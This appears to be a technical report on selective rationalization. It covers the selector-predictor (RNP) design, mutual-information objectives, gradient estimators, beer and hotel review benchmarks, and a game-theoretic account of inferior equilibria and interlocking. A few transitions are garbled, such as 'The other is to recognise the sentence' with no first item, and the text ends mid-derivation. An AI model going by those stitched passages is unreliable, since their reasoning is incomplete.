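# Rationalization as a Cooperative Game Between a Selector and a Predictor

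## The selector, the predictor and the score they share

In machine learning, rationalization is a way of building a classifier whose explanation is part of the computation. It uses two neural networks, a selector and a predictor. The selector processes the whole input and passes on a small part of it, called the rationale, which serves as the explanation of the prediction. The predictor receives only the rationale and predicts the label from it. Most research on the method concerns text, where the rationale is a few words or a sentence, but the same design also works on images and graphs.

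Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, introduced the design, and later papers refer to it as RNP, after the initials of that title. Their motive was practical: when a model's output guides a medical treatment, somebody has to be able to check what the output rests on. RNP forces the prediction through a bottleneck narrow enough for a person to read. (Terminology varies. Most papers call the selector a generator, and Lei and colleagues call the predictor an encoder.)

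Nobody marks in advance which words the selector should choose. Training scores the pair on how well the prediction matches the label, and adjusts both networks to improve that one score. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) therefore describes the pair as players in a cooperative game. Much of the later research is about whether a shared score like this leads to selections that explain anything.

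### One beer review

A review from the website BeerAdvocate, printed in *FR* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2022), illustrates the task well. The reviewer pours a bottle into a pint glass and describes a pale golden beer whose foam vanishes within seconds. In the smell, "stale cereal grains dominate", with hardly any other notes. The reviewer finds the taste watery and the finish smooth, and says there are better cheap beers. The label is "negative", but it applies only to the aroma, so most of the review is irrelevant to it.

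Write the review as a sequence of words X = (X₁, …, Xₗ). The selector reads all of it and gives each word a probability of selection. A random draw with those probabilities then yields the mask M, a list of l zeros and ones. The rationale is the product of the two, position by position:

Z = M∘X = (M₁X₁, …, MₗXₗ)

A network represents each word as a vector of numbers. Multiplying that vector by the word's mask value keeps the word if the value is one and blanks it out if the value is zero. A sensible mask for this review has ones on the remark about stale grains and zeros elsewhere. The predictor then receives that remark surrounded by blanks, and outputs probabilities for "positive" and "negative".

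Liu and colleagues observe that the selector has the text but not the label, while the predictor learns from the label without having the text. The selector must also choose among 2ˡ possible masks for a text of l words. For a 145-word review, about the average length on BeerAdvocate, that is more than 10⁴³ masks.

### The loss and the two penalties

The usual score is the cross-entropy loss:

L = E[ −log p̂(Y | M∘X) ]

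Here p̂(Y | M∘X) is the probability the predictor gives to the correct label Y, and E is the average over the labelled reviews and the random draws of the mask. The loss on a review is 0.11 if the predictor gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gives 0.5, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters of both networks to make this average small.

On its own the loss would let the selector pass on the entire review. Two penalties prevent that, and in the form that most recent papers use they read:

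Ω(M) = λ₁ · | (M₁ + … + Mₗ)/l − s | + λ₂ · Σₜ |Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁|

The first term penalizes any departure from a chosen share s of selected words. The second penalizes fragmentation by counting the places where the mask switches between zero and one. In a 150-word review with s at 10%, one unbroken run of fifteen words in the middle incurs no penalty under the first term and has two switches under the second, while fifteen words scattered through the text have thirty switches. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the two terms count relative to the prediction loss.

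Lei and colleagues used a slightly different first term, a fixed penalty for every selected word. With that term, a shorter rationale always gets a smaller penalty, and only the prediction loss keeps the selector from choosing no words. The later version penalizes selecting too little as well as too much, which makes it easier to compare methods at equal length.

### What a low loss is supposed to mean

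Why should a low loss mark a good explanation? The standard answer goes through mutual information, a measure of how far knowledge of one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For the label and the rationale it is

I(Y; Z) = E[ log ( p(Y, Z) / (p(Y) p(Z)) ) ] = H(Y) − H(Y|Z)

where H(Y), the entropy of the label, is the uncertainty before anyone reads anything, and H(Y|Z) is the uncertainty that remains after reading the rationale. With equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, H(Y) is one bit. If rationales about stale or fresh smells leave a nine-in-ten chance of one label, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the rationale is worth 0.53 bits. A selector that passed on the words "pint glass" from every review would leave the full bit.

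The criterion, then, is to choose masks that maximise I(Y; Z) within the limits on length and fragmentation. Since the data fix H(Y), this amounts to minimising H(Y|Z). The obstacle is that H(Y|Z) depends on the true probability of the label given every possible rationale, which nobody knows. The predictor stands in for it. For any predictor,

E[ −log p̂(Y|Z) ] = H(Y|Z) + E[ KL( p(·|Z) ‖ p̂(·|Z) ) ]

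The last term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the predictor's probabilities are from the true ones. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, so the loss cannot fall below H(Y|Z). *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018) derives the same inequality as a lower bound on mutual information, for a related method that explains the outputs of an already trained model. It also shows that, for each text, the ideal selector picks the subset of words under which the label would be least surprising on average.

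Minimising the loss over both networks therefore brings the predictor's probabilities closer to the true ones and leads the selector to choose rationales that leave less uncertainty. It follows, as Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) state in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, that a selector at the global minimum of the loss also satisfies the mutual-information criterion if both networks are flexible enough.

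The guarantee applies to the global minimum and depends on an accurate predictor. Until the predictor has learned to use a certain kind of rationale, its loss can be high even when the selected words are informative, and the selector's training signal does not distinguish an undertrained predictor from uninformative words. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) states this condition for the method of Chen and colleagues, whose information-theoretic interpretation holds only when the predicted probabilities equal the true conditional probabilities. With squared error as the loss, the corresponding quantity is the variance of the target given the selected words. This is the relevant quantity for the work that started the field, in which Lei and colleagues trained with squared error on star ratings rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Later authors used cross-entropy when they turned the ratings into classes,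 as Yu, Chang and colleagues did by splitting the scale at 0.6.

### Training a mask of zeros and ones

Neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The random draw of the mask prevents this, because a slight change in a word's probability usually leaves the drawn mask unchanged and occasionally flips a word from zero to one, which provides no usable gradient. Averaging the loss over all possible masks would restore the gradient, but the sum would have 2ˡ terms.

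Lei and colleagues used policy gradient, a technique from reinforcement learning also known as REINFORCE. It rests on an identity:

∇ E[ cost(M) ] = E[ cost(M) · ∇ log π(M|X) ]

Here π(M|X) is the probability that the selector gives to the mask M, the cost is the prediction loss plus the penalties, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the selector's parameters. The right-hand side is an average, so it can be estimated from a few sampled masks. Training draws several masks for the review, runs the predictor on each, and shifts the selector's probabilities towards those with lower cost. The predictor doesn't need this formula, because it can be trained with an ordinary gradient averaged over the same samples.

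The estimate is correct on average but very noisy. The loss is a single number for the whole mask, so "stale" and "glass" receive the same credit if they appear in the same low-loss selection. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, point out that the variance of this estimator grows in proportion to the number of sampled dimensions, here the number of words. In the experiments of Lei and colleagues, the rationales were poor for the first few passes through the data and improved only after some exploration. Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, still list slow and unstable training among the method's known defects. They add that the penalties can overpower the weak signal, so that the selector chooses every word or none.

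The technique that Jang and colleagues propose, Gumbel-softmax, avoids the noisy estimate by making the draw itself smooth. Suppose the selector keeps a word with probability π₁ and drops it with probability π₂. Add a random number from a fixed distribution, the Gumbel distribution, to log π₁ and another to log π₂, and take whichever sum is larger. This reproduces the original coin toss exactly, and it moves the randomness outside the network. What remains is the jump involved in taking the larger of two numbers, and a smooth function can replace it:

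y₁ = exp((log π₁ + g₁)/τ) / [ exp((log π₁ + g₁)/τ) + exp((log π₂ + g₂)/τ) ]

The g's are the random numbers, and τ, the temperature, sets how close y₁ is to zero or one. With a keep probability of 0.7 and equal noise on both sides, y₁ is 0.52 at a temperature of 10, 0.70 at a temperature of 1, and 0.9998 at 0.1. Lowering the temperature makes the masks more nearly discrete but the gradients more erratic.

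A half-selected word is a problem for an explanation because the predictor can still read it. The "straight-through" version avoids this by giving the predictor a hard zero or one and using the smooth value only to compute gradients. This makes the gradient slightly wrong but much less noisy. Jang and colleagues report losses of 72.0 for policy gradient, 58.5 for Gumbel-softmax and 59.3 for the straight-through version on a test in which a network with binary variables completes the lower half of a handwritten digit.

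Rationalization researchers soon adopted the technique. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (Bao, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used it to train RNP with faster and more stable convergence. *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables* (Bastings, Aziz and Titov, 2019) instead used a continuous random variable that can equal exactly zero or one. All of these techniques make the loss easier to minimize, but they don't establish whether it is a good objective.

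### What the design guarantees

Once the selector has fixed the mask, replacing every unselected word in the beer review changes neither the rationale Z nor the prediction, because RNP doesn't pass those words to the predictor. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* calls this property "certification of exclusion". It is the method's main advantage over explanations based on attention, the weights that many networks assign to words, because a word with a low attention weight can still change the prediction a great deal.

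However, the guarantee holds only for a fixed mask, and the selector reads the entire review before producing one. Changing an unselected word can change which other words the selector passes on, and therefore the prediction. The selector can even convey the label through the pattern of its selections instead of the meaning of the words, a failure known as encoding.

The design also doesn't guarantee that the selected words are the reason for the label. When Liu and colleagues ran RNP on the review about stale grains, the selector passed only a hyphen to the predictor, which correctly answered "negative". Exclusion held, since the prediction depended only on the hyphen, but the hyphen doesn't explain what was wrong with the beer's smell. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) points out that a rationale can be faithful to the model's prediction without being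 faithful to the relation between text and label in the data.

Mutual information does not close this gap even in principle, because it measures association of any kind. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) stress in *Is the MMI Criterion Necessary for Interpretability?* that features with no causal connection to the label can also have high mutual information with it. In beer reviews, praise for a beer's colour is a likely example of such a feature, or shortcut. Beers that look good tend to get good marks for smell, so the praise helps to predict the aroma label without being a reason for it.

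### Labels for training, marked words for testing

Researchers check whether a selection captures the real reason by comparing it with words that people have marked. The BeerAdvocate collection that Lei and colleagues used holds about 1.5 million reviews, with separate star ratings for appearance, smell, palate, taste and overall impression. For 994 of the reviews, annotators marked which aspect each sentence describes. Training uses only the texts and ratings, and the annotations serve only to test the result.

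The ratings for different aspects correlate strongly, at 63.5% on average and 79.1% for taste and overall impression. Lei and colleagues feared that this would confuse the model, so they predicted each aspect's rating from the other four with a linear regression and kept the reviews with the largest prediction errors. That left 80,000 to 90,000 reviews per aspect. They dropped taste because it still correlated too strongly with the overall score. Many later papers use these cleaned sets, so they test their methods on data where the most obvious shortcut, the correlation between aspects, is already weak.

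The other common benchmark, HotelReview, has labels for a hotel's location, service and cleanliness. Liu and colleagues (2025) give these figures for the versions they use:

| Task | Training reviews per class | Annotated reviews, positive / negative | Share of words marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer: appearance | 16,891 | 923 / 13 | 18.5% |
| Beer: aroma | 15,169 | 848 / 29 | 15.6% |
| Beer: palate | 13,652 | 785 / 20 | 12.4% |
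| Hotel: location | 7,236 | 104 / 96 | 8.5% |
| Hotel: service | 50,742 | 101 / 99 | 11.5% |
| Hotel: cleanliness | 75,049 | 99 / 101 | 8.9% |

The annotated beer reviews are almost all positive. A predictor that always answered "positive" would be right on 97% of those annotated for aroma. Scores for rationale quality on the beer data therefore barely measure the quality of rationales for negative reviews, such as the one about stale grains.

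Lei and colleagues measured precision on beer reviews, the share of selected words that fall in a sentence about the right aspect. Their better selector reached 96.3% for appearance, 95.1% for smell and 80.2% for palate. A model that chose about as many words by attention weight reached 80.6%, 88.4% and 65.3%. In a second experiment, on finding similar questions in a technical forum, rationales with 11.6% of the words scored 54.6 on a standard ranking measure, slightly better than the 53.0 for full question bodies.

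Precision flatters short selections, though. One word from the right sentence scores 100%. The smell selector passed on only 7% of the text, and since annotators mark about 16% of a review for aroma, it must have missed more than half of the relevant words. Later papers therefore add recall, the share of marked words that the selector finds, and combine the two:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

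In one run of RNP on aroma by Liu and colleagues (2025), the selector chose 10% of the words, with a precision of 81.3%, a recall of 52.4% and a rationale F1 of 63.7%. Length limits the score here too. People marked 16% of the text, so even a perfect selector that chose only 10% would have an F1 of about 78%.

### The pair as players

Game theory deals with situations where the result of one party's choice depends on what the others choose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* includes in its definition that the outcome may be one none of the parties intended. Here the players are the selector and the predictor. Neither has wishes, but the vocabulary fits because their two separate sets of parameters adjust to a result that depends on both.

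A player's strategy specifies what it does for every possible input. The selector's strategy assigns probabilities to masks for each possible review, and the predictor's assigns probabilities to labels for each possible rationale. A player's payoff is the number its training is meant to increase, here the negative of the prediction loss. The length and fragmentation penalties limit the selector's choice of masks and do not depend on the predictor.

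A best response is the strategy that does best for one player when the other player's strategy is fixed. If the selector always passes the predictor the sentence about smell, the predictor's best response is to learn how such sentences relate to the label. If the selector passes it hyphens, the best response is to learn whatever the hyphens reveal about the label. The selector's best response is to choose, for each review, the allowed mask from which the current predictor predicts the label most accurately. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing alone, though both might gain by changing together.

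The selector and the predictor play what textbooks call a common-payoff game, in which every player receives the same payoff. Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *Game Theory Intro*, class such games as pure coordination, at the opposite end from zero-sum games, where one player can gain only at the other's expense. Their example in *Game Theory Week 1* has two players who must choose the same side, left or right, as drivers on a road do. Common-payoff games belong to noncooperative game theory, so the word "cooperative" can mislead readers who know some game theory. There it usually refers to games in which players form coalitions and divide what the coalition earns, which the selector and the predictor do not do. Shapley values, which another family of explanation methods uses to divide credit for a prediction among the input features, come from the theory of those coalition games.

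The selector and the predictor share a payoff, but that does not guarantee they will find the best rationale, because the game can have several equilibria, some better than others. In *Learnable Game-theoretic Policy Optimization for Data-centric Self-explanation Rationalization*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) attribute uninformative rationales with correct predictions to the pair settling in one of the worse equilibria.

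## Why a shared payoff still allows several equilibria

A little notation is enough to prove that the selector and the predictor can be stuck with a poor selection even though they share every gain. Let Π be the set of selector strategies that respect the limits on length and fragmentation, and F the set of predictor strategies. If the selector plays π and the predictor plays f, both receive

u(π, f) = −L(π, f) = E[ log f(Y | M∘X) ]

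where π supplies the probabilities of the masks. The pair (π\*, f\*) is a Nash equilibrium if two conditions hold:

u(π\*, f\*) ≥ u(π, f\*) for every π in Π

u(π\*, f\*) ≥ u(π\*, f) for every f in F

Suppose that (π\*, f\*) has the highest payoff of all pairs. If the selector switches to another strategy π, the new pair (π, f\*) can't have a higher payoff. The same is true if the predictor switches. Neither player gains by changing alone, so the best pair is always an equilibrium.

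The proof works because both players share one payoff function. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player has a separate one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, joint silence is better for both prisoners than joint confession but is not an equilibrium, because each gains by confessing alone. With a shared payoff, neither player can gain at the other's expense.

An equilibrium need not have the highest possible payoff. In a table of shared payoffs with a row for each selector strategy and a column for each predictor strategy, an equilibrium is a cell whose payoff is at least as high as any other in its row or column. A cell in a different row and column may have a higher payoff, but both players have to change strategy to reach it.

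### A table with two stable pairs

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* gives a table of exactly this kind. The text has two sentences, and sentence 1 is the more informative about the label. The selector passes on one of them, and the predictor is tuned to one of them, meaning that it has learned to predict from that sentence and does badly on the other. The payoffs are made-up negative losses:

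| | Predictor tuned to sentence 1 | Predictor tuned to sentence 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Selector picks sentence 1 | −1 | −10 |
| Selector picks sentence 2 | −20 | −2 |

The top left cell is an equilibrium because a change by the selector alone lowers the shared payoff from −1 to −20, and a change by the predictor alone lowers it to −10. The bottom right cell is also an equilibrium, since a change by the selector alone lowers the payoff from −2 to −10, and a change by the predictor alone lowers it to −20. The bottom right cell is called an inferior equilibrium because its shared payoff is lower than that of another equilibrium of the same game.

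The paper discusses only these two equilibria. The table has a third, in which both players randomise, and the calculation used to analyse it below is original to this report.

Let p be the probability that the selector picks sentence 1, and q the probability that the predictor is tuned to it. Picking sentence 1 earns the selector −q − 10(1 − q), and picking sentence 2 earns it −20q − 2(1 − q). The two are equal at q = 8/27. For the predictor, tuning to sentence 1 earns −p − 20(1 − p) and tuning to sentence 2 earns −10p − 2(1 − p), which are equal at p = 2/3. With those probabilities neither player can gain by changing alone, and the payoff is −22/3, or about −7.3, far below either pure equilibrium. The payoff for any p and q can then be written as

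u(p, q) = −22/3 + 27 (p − 2/3)(q − 8/27)

### Where each starting point leads

The last formula shows that the mixed equilibrium marks the boundary between starting points that lead to one pure equilibrium and those that lead to the other. If p is above 2/3 and q is above 8/27, each player gains by raising its own value further, and the pair ends at sentence 1. If both are below these thresholds, the pair ends at sentence 2. When starting values of p and q are drawn uniformly, 23% fall into the first region and 20% into the second.

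In the remaining 57% of starting points, the players' best responses favor different equilibria, so the outcome depends on who adapts first. For example, at p = q = 1/2, the selector picks sentence 1 half the time. This is below the 2/3 threshold, so a predictor that adapts first tunes to sentence 2. The selector then follows, and the pair is stuck at a payoff of −2. If the selector adapts first, it chooses sentence 1 because q is well above 8/27, and the pair reaches −1. Over all starting points, the pair reaches the better equilibrium one third of the time when the predictor fully adapts first, and 70% of the time when the selector does.

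Gradient training changes both probabilities a little at a time. With equal step sizes, the dividing line is p + q = 26/27, and 54% of starting points lead to the better equilibrium. None of these percentages describes a real network, since they depend on invented payoffs and an even spread of starting points. But they show that the players' relative speeds can matter as much as where training starts.

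Training does not stay at the mixed equilibrium, because any small push that raises or lowers both probabilities grows. This fits the general result in *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025), where collective rationality means that no other joint choice makes every player strictly better off. The mixed equilibrium here fails that condition, because both players are strictly better off at either pure equilibrium.

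### Deriving the payoffs from data

An invented example, again an original calculation, tests whether such payoffs could come from actual text or depend on convenient numbers. A fair coin toss determines the label. Each sentence has a pleasant or unpleasant tone. Sentence 1 is about the beer's smell, and its tone matches the label in 90% of reviews. Sentence 2 is about what the reviewer had expected before opening the bottle, and its tone matches the label in only 30%, because people mention high hopes mostly when the beer disappoints them. The predictor receives the tone but isn't told which sentence it came from.

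Sentence 2 is still informative: a predictor that reverses its tone is right 70% of the time. A predictor tuned to sentence 1 gives a probability of 0.9 to the label that matches the tone, and one tuned to sentence 2 gives it 0.3. If the selected sentence matches with frequency m and the predictor gives a match the probability r, the loss in bits is

L(m, r) = −m log₂ r − (1 − m) log₂(1 − r)

The negative logarithms are 0.1520 for 0.9, 3.3219 for 0.1, 1.7370 for 0.3 and 0.5146 for 0.7.

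| Selected | Tuned to | Calculation | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence 1 | Sentence 1 | 0.9 × 0.1520 + 0.1 × 3.3219 | 0.469 |
| Sentence 1 | Sentence 2 | 0.9 × 1.7370 + 0.1 × 0.5146 | 1.615 |
| Sentence 2 | Sentence 1 | 0.3 × 0.1520 + 0.7 × 3.3219 | 2.371 |
| Sentence 2 | Sentence 2 | 0.3 × 1.7370 + 0.7 × 0.5146 | 0.881 |

As before, the loss rises if only one player changes. It goes from 0.881 bits to 1.615 if the selector changes and to 2.371 if the predictor changes, so the pair stays with the worse sentence and 70% accuracy, although 90% is possible.

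The selector stays where it is because moving to sentence 1 would increase the loss. The loss has two parts, the remaining uncertainty and the predictor's divergence from the true probabilities, and a matched pair has only the first. Moving to sentence 1 would remove 0.412 bits of uncertainty (0.881 − 0.469) but add 1.146 bits of divergence, because the predictor would treat every pleasant remark as a bad sign. In general, a selection is an inferior equilibrium when switching to any better selection would add more divergence than the uncertainty it would remove.

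In this example, selecting sentence 2 is an equilibrium only if the two sentences usually indicate opposite labels. If sentence 2 matched the label 60% of the time, a predictor tuned to it would have a loss of 0.971 bits on sentence 2 but only 0.796 bits on sentence 1, so the selector would gain by switching to sentence 1.

A real predictor can also hedge, which the table leaves out. If the selector picks sentence 1 with probability p, the tone matches the label with frequency 0.3 + 0.6p, and the best predictor assigns a match that same probability. The selector's best response is sentence 1 if this probability is above one half and sentence 2 if it is below. The best response therefore switches at p = 1/3, where the tone carries no information about the label and the loss is one bit. As p goes from 0 to 1, the loss of a fully adapted predictor rises from 0.881 to 1 and then falls to 0.469.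 This pattern follows from the paper's theorem that the loss is concave in the selection probabilities.

The other is to recognise the sentence. Words about smell differ from words about expectations, so a real predictor can learn a separate rule for each sentence without making its predictions on the other worse. The inferior equilibrium still survives. If the selector always sends sentence 2, the predictor never receives sentence 1, and its rule for sentence 1 can be anything. Suppose that rule gives both labels a probability of one half. The loss would then be one bit on sentence 1 against 0.881 on sentence 2, so the selector has no reason to switch, and the predictor gains nothing by improving a rule it never uses. This equilibrium is fragile, because the selector would switch if the predictor gave a match on sentence 1 a probability of just 0.56.

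*Learning to Cooperate via Policy Search*, by Peshkin, Kim and colleagues, describes a game with the same structure. The first of two agents chooses between a safe branch, which pays both agents 5, and a risky branch, which pays both 10 if their next actions agree and −10 if they differ. If the second agent would choose each action on the risky branch with a probability between 0.25 and 0.75, the first does best to take the safe branch. The second agent then receives 5 whatever it would have done on the risky branch, so it has no incentive to commit to one action there, and without that commitment the first agent has no incentive to take the risky branch.

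### Coordination games and teams

Game theorists call games like these coordination games. The simplest is Hi-lo, which the Stanford Encyclopedia takes from the economist David Kreps: two players get 10 each if both choose the first option, 1 each if both choose the second, and nothing if they differ. Both matches are Nash equilibria. People who see the table would surely choose the first option, but nothing in the definition of equilibrium favors that choice. Radzvilas (2016), in *Strategic Interdependence, Hypothetical Bargaining, and Mutual Advantage in Non-Cooperative Games*, describes theories that try to justify it by having players look for the outcome that is good for everyone and then do their part in it. Gradient training has no such step, since it compares the current parameters only with slightly different ones and never compares the four cells of a table.

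Team decision theory fits the selector and the predictor more closely, because it deals with members who share an objective but have different information. In *Deviation Between Team-Optimal Solution and Nash Equilibrium in Flow Assignment Problems*, Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025) state the result above for such teams: a team-optimal strategy is always a Nash equilibrium, but a Nash equilibrium need not be team-optimal. Team theorists call a Nash equilibrium a "person-by-person" optimum. The term describes the bottom right cell well, because each member's choice there is the best one given the other's, but a different pair of choices would give the team a higher payoff.

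Team theory also offers conditions under which the problem disappears. *Optimal Solutions to Infinite-Player Stochastic Teams and Mean-Field Teams* (2018) summarises work by Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner on static teams, in which no member's information depends on what another member does. In such teams, a person-by-person optimum is guaranteed to be best for the team if the cost is convex (roughly bowl-shaped in all the decisions together) and meets some minor regularity conditions.

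The selector and the predictor fail both requirements. The predictor's only information is what the selector passes on, so the team is dynamic in the terms of Xu and colleagues. The loss in the two-sentence table is also a saddle, so it is not convex. It is linear in p for fixed q and in q for fixed p, but it falls in two opposite directions when both change together.

*On the Optimality of Implicit Feedback in Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies a closer analogue, in which a transmitter decides what to send over an unreliable link, a receiver acts on what arrives, and both get the same reward. Optimising the two in turn reaches only a local optimum. The paper measures the possible loss by the "price of anarchy", the difference between the best payoff and that of the worst equilibrium. In the two-sentence table, this difference is 1 if we count only the pure equilibria and 19/3 if we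 also count the mixed one.

Common-payoff games are potential games, meaning that a single function tracks how much each player gains by changing strategy alone. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games* (2022) cites the classical result that players in such games reach a Nash equilibrium in finitely many steps if they switch to better responses one at a time. With a shared payoff and finitely many strategies, this holds because every switch raises the shared payoff, so no pair of strategies can recur. The result does not determine which equilibrium the players reach.

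### Stag hunts and climbing games

The stag hunt is the usual example of learners that end up in the worse equilibrium. Two hunters can track a stag together or catch hares separately. In the version in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021), each gets 4 if both hunt the stag and 1 if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets a large negative payoff c and the other gets 3. Tang and colleagues proved an upper bound on the probability that policy gradient from random starting points finds the stag equilibrium. The bound is 16% when c = −10 and 2% when c = −100. In their experiments with a modern policy-gradient algorithm and values of c from −5 to −100, the learners rarely reached the stag equilibrium.

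The stag hunt is an imperfect comparison for rationalization because its better equilibrium is also the riskier one, since a lone stag hunter suffers while the partner does fine. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) lists as a known failure that noisy independent learners select the less risky ("risk-dominant") equilibrium over the better-paying one. The usual measure of an equilibrium's safety is the product of what each player would lose by deviating alone. In the two-sentence table, this is 19 × 9 = 171 for the better equilibrium and 8 × 18 = 144 for the worse, so the better one is also safer. The same holds in every two-by-two common-payoff game of this type, because the mismatched payoffs are the same for both players and the better equilibrium lies further above each of them. With only two options per player, a shared payoff therefore removes the stag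 hunt's conflict between safety and payoff, but the inferior equilibrium remains.

With three options the conflict can return. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) prints the shared payoffs of the climbing game, which Caroline Claus and Craig Boutilier devised in 1998:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 6 | 5 |
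| Row 2 | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| Row 3 | 11 | −30 | 0 |

The best cell, at row 3 and column 1, has a payoff of 11. But against an untrained partner who chooses at random, row 3 averages −6.3 and row 1 averages 3.7, while column 3 is the best column on average. The learners therefore start in row 1 and column 3, with a payoff of 5. The column player then raises the payoff to 6 by moving to column 2, and the row player raises it to 7 by moving to row 2. They stop there because moving to row 3 or column 1 lowers the payoff by 37 unless both players move at once. *Negative Update Intervals in Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) uses the term "relative overgeneralisation" for learners' preference for an action that does tolerably well with any partner over one that is excellent with the right partner.

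A selector has far more than three strategies, so the climbing game is probably the better guide. A phrase that determines the label but needs careful reading is like row 3, because it helps only once the predictor has learned to read it. A vague word of praise in the review works fairly well from the start.

Putting one optimiser in charge of both networks does not remove the trap if that optimiser learns by small gradient steps. Garrido-Merchán warns that a common-payoff game reduces to a single decision problem only for a central planner, and such a planner picks the best joint action, which a gradient learner may never reach. Peshkin and colleagues proved that agents who each follow the gradient for their own parameters make the same updates as one learner following the gradient for all of them, provided that the agents choose their actions independently and learn simultaneously. They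 also proved that every strict Nash equilibrium, one where any change by a single player lowers the payoff, is a local optimum for this kind of learning. Both pure equilibria in the two-sentence table are strict, so a single gradient learner can get stuck at either.

### Two kinds of wrong solution

An inferior equilibrium has a lower payoff than the right solution, so comparing losses can reveal it, and a better search can in principle escape it. The crudest method is to train several times from different starting points and keep the run with the lowest loss. If each start had the 54% chance calculated above, the chance that all ten of ten runs miss the better equilibrium would be less than 1 in 2,000. Real starting points are not spread so evenly, and ten runs may share the same bias.

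More refined methods exist for other games. Tang and colleagues train on copies of the game with random payoffs, then test the strategies in the original game. For the stag hunt, they proved that training on N copies finds the better equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, or 99.4% for ten copies. *Learning Equilibria in Coordination Games via Minorization-Maximization* (2026) adds a small term to the game so that only one equilibrium remains, and its learning scheme converges to the equilibrium that maximises the game's potential.

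None of this helps if the wrong solution has the highest payoff. Suppose sentence 2 in the invented example praises or criticises the beer's colour, and its tone matches the aroma label 95% of the time. A predictor tuned to this shortcut has a loss of 0.286 bits, against 0.469 for one tuned to the remark about smell. The right solution is no longer even an equilibrium, because when the predictor is tuned to the remark about smell, the selector can lower the loss from 0.469 to 0.310 by switching to the colour. Restarting and keeping the lowest loss would pick the colour every time, and a better search method would only find it sooner. The same goes for encoding, where the pattern of selection conveys the label. Removing such solutions requires changing the payoff, the information each player receives, or the data.

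The literature often conflates inferior equilibria with cases where a shortcut predicts the label better than the correct rationale does. Zhao and colleagues treat shortcuts, encoding and other uninformative selections as suboptimal rationales, and attribute them all to a selector that has stopped exploring. Their analysis assumes that the correct rationale has the lowest loss. This assumption holds for inferior equilibria but fails when a shortcut has a lower loss.

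If people have marked the right words, we can train a new predictor on those words alone and compare its loss with the trained pair's. A higher loss for the pair means it is stuck in a worse equilibrium, while a lower loss means the payoff itself rewards selecting the wrong words. In the first version of the example, the pair's loss is 0.881 bits and the new predictor's is 0.469, so the pair is stuck. With the colour shortcut, the pair's loss is 0.286 bits, so the problem is the payoff. This comparison is difficult on the beer data because so few of the annotated reviews are negative.

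## How training locks the pair onto a worse selection

An inferior equilibrium matters only if training reaches it. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* introduced the term "interlocking" for the process that leads the selector and predictor into such an equilibrium and keeps them there. The predictor adapts to a poor selection and does badly on any other, so training does not push the selector to change.

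At the start of training, the selector's probabilities are nearly even, so the predictor receives every kind of sentence and fits them all about equally badly. Then one kind starts to give a slightly lower loss, perhaps by chance or because its vocabulary is easy to learn. The selector raises the probability of such sentences, so the predictor gets more training on them and less on the rest. This widens the difference in loss, which leads the selector to raise the probability again, until it passes on nothing else. Switching to a better sentence would not lower the loss at that point, because the predictor has not learned to use it.

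Liu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Practical Gaps in Using Cross Entropy to Implement Maximum Mutual Information*, measured how quickly the selection settles. They trained RNP on the appearance of beers and compared the selector's masks for the same reviews before and after a single update. Early in training, the two masks differed widely. After about 100 epochs (passes through the training data), an update changed only about 4% of the selection, or at most two words per review. Accuracy on the training reviews kept rising after that, but accuracy on the validation reviews and overlap with human-marked words stayed flat, because the predictor was fitting accidental details of an almost fixed selection.

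In a second test, on hotel reviews, Liu and colleagues gave RNP's trained predictor the words that people had marked. On some tasks it was much less accurate with those words than with the selector's choice. They conclude that the predictor had failed to learn the marked words, assuming that marked words are the most informative. That assumption can fail, since a shortcut may carry more information than the right words. But when they trained the predictor on a wider range of selections, it did better on the marked words, which supports their conclusion.

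In *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024) point out that the predictor's output shifts a little with every update, whereas a rounded mask stays the same until some word's score crosses the threshold. The predictor can therefore overfit to one selection over many updates before the mask changes, which makes the locking worse.

### The loss after the predictor has adapted

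The 2021 paper traces interlocking to the shape of the loss. Take any selection policy π, let the predictor adapt to it completely, and record the loss that remains:

L\*(π) = min over f of L(π, f)

The best selector minimizes L\*. The paper proves that L\* is concave, meaning that on a straight line between two policies, the loss is never lower than the corresponding weighted average of the losses at the two ends. Gradient descent therefore isn't guaranteed a single valley to find, as it would be if L\* were convex.

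A point on that line is a mixture of two policies, π and π′, that gives each mask the probability βπ + (1 − β)π′ for some β between 0 and 1. In effect, the selector follows π in a fraction β of cases and π′ in the rest.

The first is that the loss is linear in the policy as long as the predictor stays fixed. The loss is an average over masks, weighted by their probabilities, so mixing the probabilities mixes the losses in the same proportion:

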